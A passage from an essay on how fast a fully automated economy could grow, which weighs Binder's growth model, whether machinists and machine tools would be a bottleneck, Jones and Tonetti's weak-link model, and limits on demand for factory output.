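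Binder expects regulation to slow growth but doubts that governments could prevent it. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States held back while China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the machines, while the potential profits kept growing.

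That argument is weaker in the first few years of growth. Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, but growth in Binder's own model starts more slowly. With half of output saved and a six-month building delay, the leader has four times its original energy supply after 6.6 years. A country that started two years later has about 2.2 times its own by then, so if the two began equal, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.8 rather than four. A short pause to negotiate would therefore give up much less of a lead in the first few years than later on.

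Slow adoption would also delay the start. Binder considers a few years of delay minor compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do every job, which might be in 2030 or 2050. A delay of a few years could still matter a great deal to someone trying to prepare.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The objection is fair for the calculations, which assume full automation and don't estimate its probability. Binder's case that growth would follow rests on the argument about competition, and the input-output tables contain no evidence about how governments behave.

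People could also consume more of the output and let the economy grow more slowly. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would still double every 20 months, and that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. In the full model, people who save 60–80% of output consume less at first, but within a few years they consume more than people who save less, because their economy has grown much faster. This gives people a reason to save more, provided they expect to live long enough to enjoy the gains and trust the factories' owners to share them.

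## Whether machining is the bottleneck

People who call machining the bottleneck can mean either of two independent claims. Some mean that an economy running without people couldn't build lathes and mills fast enough, so machine tools would set its doubling time. Others mean that cutting metal will be among the last factory jobs to need people, which would delay the start of such an economy.

### How quickly machine tools replace themselves

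Binder's payback times can be used to check the claim about machine tools. A sector's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough of the sector's own product to replace that capital. Suppose machine tool makers produce $10 billion of machine tools a year, and duplicating their plants would take $790 million of machine tools, including those installed in the new plants and those suppliers wear out making everything else the plants need. The payback time is then 0.079 years, or 29 days, which is Binder's figure for the sector.

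The table gives payback times in days for the round-the-clock automated economy described in the previous section.

| Sector | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 | 572 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Machine tool manufacturing | 29 | 29 |
| Machine shops | 19 | 19 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 | 17 |
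| Computing | 10 | 10 |

In the solar economy, machine tools are far from being the bottleneck. Binder's capital figure for machine-tool makers is only a rough average, but the payback time for machine tools would have to be nearly 20 times longer to match that of solar power. But with today's energy sources, machine tools and electric power have about the same payback time.

A 29-day payback doesn't mean the stock of machine tools could double every few weeks, because most machine tools go to other industries. Suppose that adding $1 a year of machine tool output takes $0.08 of machine tools and $0.60 of steel, while adding $1 a year of steel output takes $0.05 of steel and $0.60 of machine tools. If each industry needed only its own product to grow, it could double in three weeks or less. Because each has to send most of its output to the other, together they can grow at a rate of only about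 1.5 a year, doubling every five and a half months.

Those figures are invented, but Binder's calculation gives a similar result. If energy were free, the fossil-fuelled economy could grow at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.15, and capital goods such as machine tools and steel would then limit its growth. Machine tools would therefore help limit growth only after the energy problem was solved, and faster toolmaking would help only if steel production kept up.

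The 19-day figure for machine shops is also based on the assumption that robots can do everything a machinist does. It doesn't indicate when they will be able to.

### How scarce machinists are

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* reports that the United States had 288,300 machinists in 2025 and 56,700 tool and die makers, who make the moulds and dies that other factories use. It projects 1% more machinists and 9% fewer tool and die makers by 2035. It also projects about 30,400 openings a year across the two trades, all to replace people who retire or change occupation.

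The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Metal and Plastic Machine Workers* counts another 177,100 CNC operators and 28,300 CNC programmers in 2024. It projects that by 2034 there will be 11% fewer operators and 13% more programmers, because computer-controlled machines need fewer people to run them and more to program them. Programmers also earn nearly a third more than operators.

These figures don't measure a shortage, because employers may fill the openings easily. Pay is a better indicator, since employers who can't find workers usually have to offer more. The median machinist earned $56,150 in 2024 and $58,750 in 2025, a rise of 4.6%, while median pay for all occupations rose 3.0%. One year of slightly faster pay growth suggests that machinists are somewhat hard to find, but not that the industry is about to run out of them.

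A shortage would become much more serious if machining were the last job that needed people. Apprenticeships take several years. If each machinist trained one apprentice every four years, the number of machinists would double every four years, and an economy that needed them in fixed proportion could grow no faster than about 0.17 a year. That is far slower than any of Binder's estimates. Employers could expand the workforce faster by having a few experts plan the work for many operators, since the bureau says CNC operators need at most about a year of training.

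### Saville's data centre argument

In *We've Been Funding the Bits and Ignoring the Atoms*, Theo Saville (2026) makes the best-developed case that machinists are already a bottleneck. He argues that the AI industry has overlooked its dependence on machine shops. Saville runs CloudNC, which sells AI-based CAM software, and he acknowledges his commercial interest in the subject.

Saville estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with 108,000 AI chips contains $16–57 million of machining, or about $150–530 per chip. Liquid cooling accounts for about 60% of it. Each chip needs a cold plate, a slab of copper or aluminium with fine channels that carry coolant. Air can no longer cool the most powerful chips, so a new data centre needs more machining than an older one.

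The machining workforce is ageing. Saville counts about 134,000 machinists between 50 and 64, more than a third of the 354,800 total, which appears to include tool and die makers. Weapons makers also want to hire machinists.

Saville's national estimate doesn't follow from the estimate for one site. Saville expects the equivalent of 160–200 such data centres a year to need $8–20 billion of machining. At $16–57 million each, they would need $2.6–11.4 billion, or about $5 billion at Saville's central figure of $29 million. *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines* (Saville, 2026) values CNC machining as a $180 billion industry in its author's note. At the central figure, data centres would therefore add about 3% to the industry's work, which could lengthen delivery times for cold plates without stopping construction.

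Data centre owners could also afford to pay more. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips for one site would cost over $3 billion, so doubling the price of all the machining would raise the total by less than 1%. Saville replies, in effect, that this money doesn't reach machinists, because machine shops are four contracts removed from the owner and the shops' direct customers refuse to pay more. That could delay a response, but an owner with $3 billion of idle chips has a strong reason to find out which part is missing.

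Saville says that most shops use their spindles less than half the time, and that every owner complains that they can't find people to program the machines. MachineMetrics' data also show low utilisation, but the most common reason for downtime in them is a shortage of operators, not programmers. Data centres seem a poor example of a programming shortage, because a site's 108,000 cold plates probably share a few designs and would need only a handful of programs.

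Saville calculates that if a machinist who programs two parts a day could program ten, the shop's output would rise fivefold. That is true only if programming takes up all of the machinist's time. Suppose a job takes 4 hours of programming and 12 hours of setting up, tending and measuring. Cutting the programming by 80% reduces the total from 16 hours to 12.8, so the same people get 25% more done. If programming were the main constraint, an autofactory would be easier to build, because programming is the part of a machinist's work that software already does best.

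### When one scarce task holds back the rest

Economists call a task a weak link if doing more of everything else can't make up for a shortage of it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of growth around this idea. People or machines can do each task, and total output Y depends on the amounts of all the tasks, Yᵢ:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and axles. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for very little of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so every task is essential.

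Suppose that some tasks suddenly become free and unlimited while the rest stay as they are. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 0.9%. If AI did all the work that people can do at a computer, roughly a third of GDP, the gain would be about 19%. The Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19% gain from a later article by Jones, in which cognitive work is half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

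The formula also applies to machining. At median pay, the machinists, toolmakers, operators and programmers counted above together earn about $31 billion a year, or 0.1% of US GDP. Making their work free and unlimited would raise output by about 0.04%. If instead everything else becomes free and unlimited while the amount of machining stays the same, s is 99.9%, and output rises about 19-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it stops growing.

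The 19-fold figure would be less than 6 if σ were 0.2, and 1,000 if σ were 0.5. In the short run σ must be close to zero for machining, since no number of spare motors will replace a missing shaft. Over several years it should be higher, because designers can redesign parts to be cast, moulded or stamped, and displaced workers could learn to machine. The calculation is too crude to predict when growth would stop, but it shows why machining can look trivial in today's statistics and still matter a great deal if it is the last job that needs people.

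### Why forecasts of growth differ so much

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth.

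The result is very different if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means that the model breaks down.

These estimates are still changing. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and found that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than without the acceleration. Critics still quote those figures. By May, in slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) put growth in the fast case at 13% by 2040.

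Whether growth explodes depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If σ is 0.3, it is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%

where x is how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks each year, 0.5% is how fast people get better at those tasks, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. Growth keeps accelerating without limit if Φ is above 1, which requires x to be above about 1.75%. The historical figure for private business is 1.7%, and the figure for the computer industry is 4%.

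The historical estimate is therefore very close to the threshold, and imprecise. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slow forecast could easily be right, but the data don't rule out an eventual explosion.

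Jones and Tonetti name Trammell and Korinek, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), among the economists who show that growth could explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Their own model is consistent with this. If machines eventually do every task, output becomes proportional to the stock of machines, as in Trammell and Korinek's formula once human labour no longer matters. But if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow version of the model, these two cases look almost identical for 75 years.

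The main difference is therefore whether essential tasks will keep needing people, and for how long. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, argues that σ stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer involve human labour. The blog's author expects robots to match a typical person at general work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He or she reads Jones's slower case as putting such robots in the 2040s or later, which would explain nearly all of the disagreement.

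A survey of experts, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), points to a different explanation. It found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. The two explanations could both be true if some experts imagine capable AI with equally capable robots and others imagine it without them.

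Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to another assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model, that new ideas improve every task at once, because real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them back. Machining already attracts some of this effort. Saville reports that Hadrian raised $260 million to build automated machining factories, and CloudNC has raised over $75 million. If machining were the only obstacle to an economy that doubled every year, investors would presumably spend thousands of times as much. But more spending doesn't always bring a solution sooner, and Coey admits that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a better one.

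An autofactory also has fewer weak links than a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that may need people for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport. These jobs matter for GDP, but building a lathe doesn't require them. Factory output could therefore grow very quickly while GDP grew slowly, because people would spend more of their income on services that still required human workers. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to factory work, and an autofactory can't easily do without wiring, maintenance or machining.

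### Other candidates

Once robots can do all the work, energy is the most likely bottleneck other than machining, at least if it comes from ordinary solar farms. Thin, short-lived panels might remove that limit (see the previous section), but they are untested.

Computer chips are a more likely bottleneck than machine tools in an economy that doubles every few months. In the payback table, computing replaces its own capital in ten days, but that figure compares dollars of output with dollars of capital and leaves out the 90 days it takes to make an advanced chip. Binder's energy accounts also suggest that chip factories are slow. A plant for silicon power devices takes 151 days by the measure that gave 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell.

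Robot hands would limit growth earlier, while manufacturers are still building the first hundred million robots. This is partly a machining problem, because making more reducers, the scarcest component, requires precise machine tools and people who can keep them precise. More machining capacity would mean more robots, which could then take over some of the machining. Bayesian Investor considers the remaining obstacles in robotics to be mostly ordinary hardware engineering. That may be right, but anithite thinks that kind of engineering is scarce.

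Assembly may need people for longer than machining does, because a fixture can hold a rigid part in a known position but not a floppy cable. A factory might therefore machine all of its own metal parts without people and still need them for assembly.

### Who would buy the output

Even a factory that could copy itself without people would stop growing if nobody wanted more of its products. The optimistic answer is that people buy far more of a good when it becomes cheap enough, and computing is the best example. Jones notes that a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as computers did in the early 1970s, yet information technology has stayed at roughly 3–4.5% of US output since the mid-1980s. As prices collapsed, people bought so much more computing that the industry's share of output didn't shrink.

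People soon have enough of many manufactured goods, unlike computing. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year. If production doubled every year, after seven years it would reach 11.5 billion a year, more than one for every person alive. Long before that, cars would be too hard to sell to justify building another car factory.

Feynman's Autofacs would run into this problem if they relied on selling small metal parts. A billion of them sharing the whole $180 billion machining market would earn $180 a year each, which would not pay for a $1,000 starter pack. Lower prices would attract new customers, but spending on machined parts would have to rise more than fivefold just to cover the cost of the packs in a year.

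In a fast-growing economy, however, most machines go to other factories, power plants and data centres rather than to consumers. Investors will keep paying for these only while they expect someone to want the final product, but there is a lot of unmet demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take over three doublings. For poor people to afford those goods, the goods would have to become very cheap or someone would have to share the income. After that, continued doubling would depend on buyers whose demand is almost unlimited, such as governments in an arms race or companies building ever more computing power.
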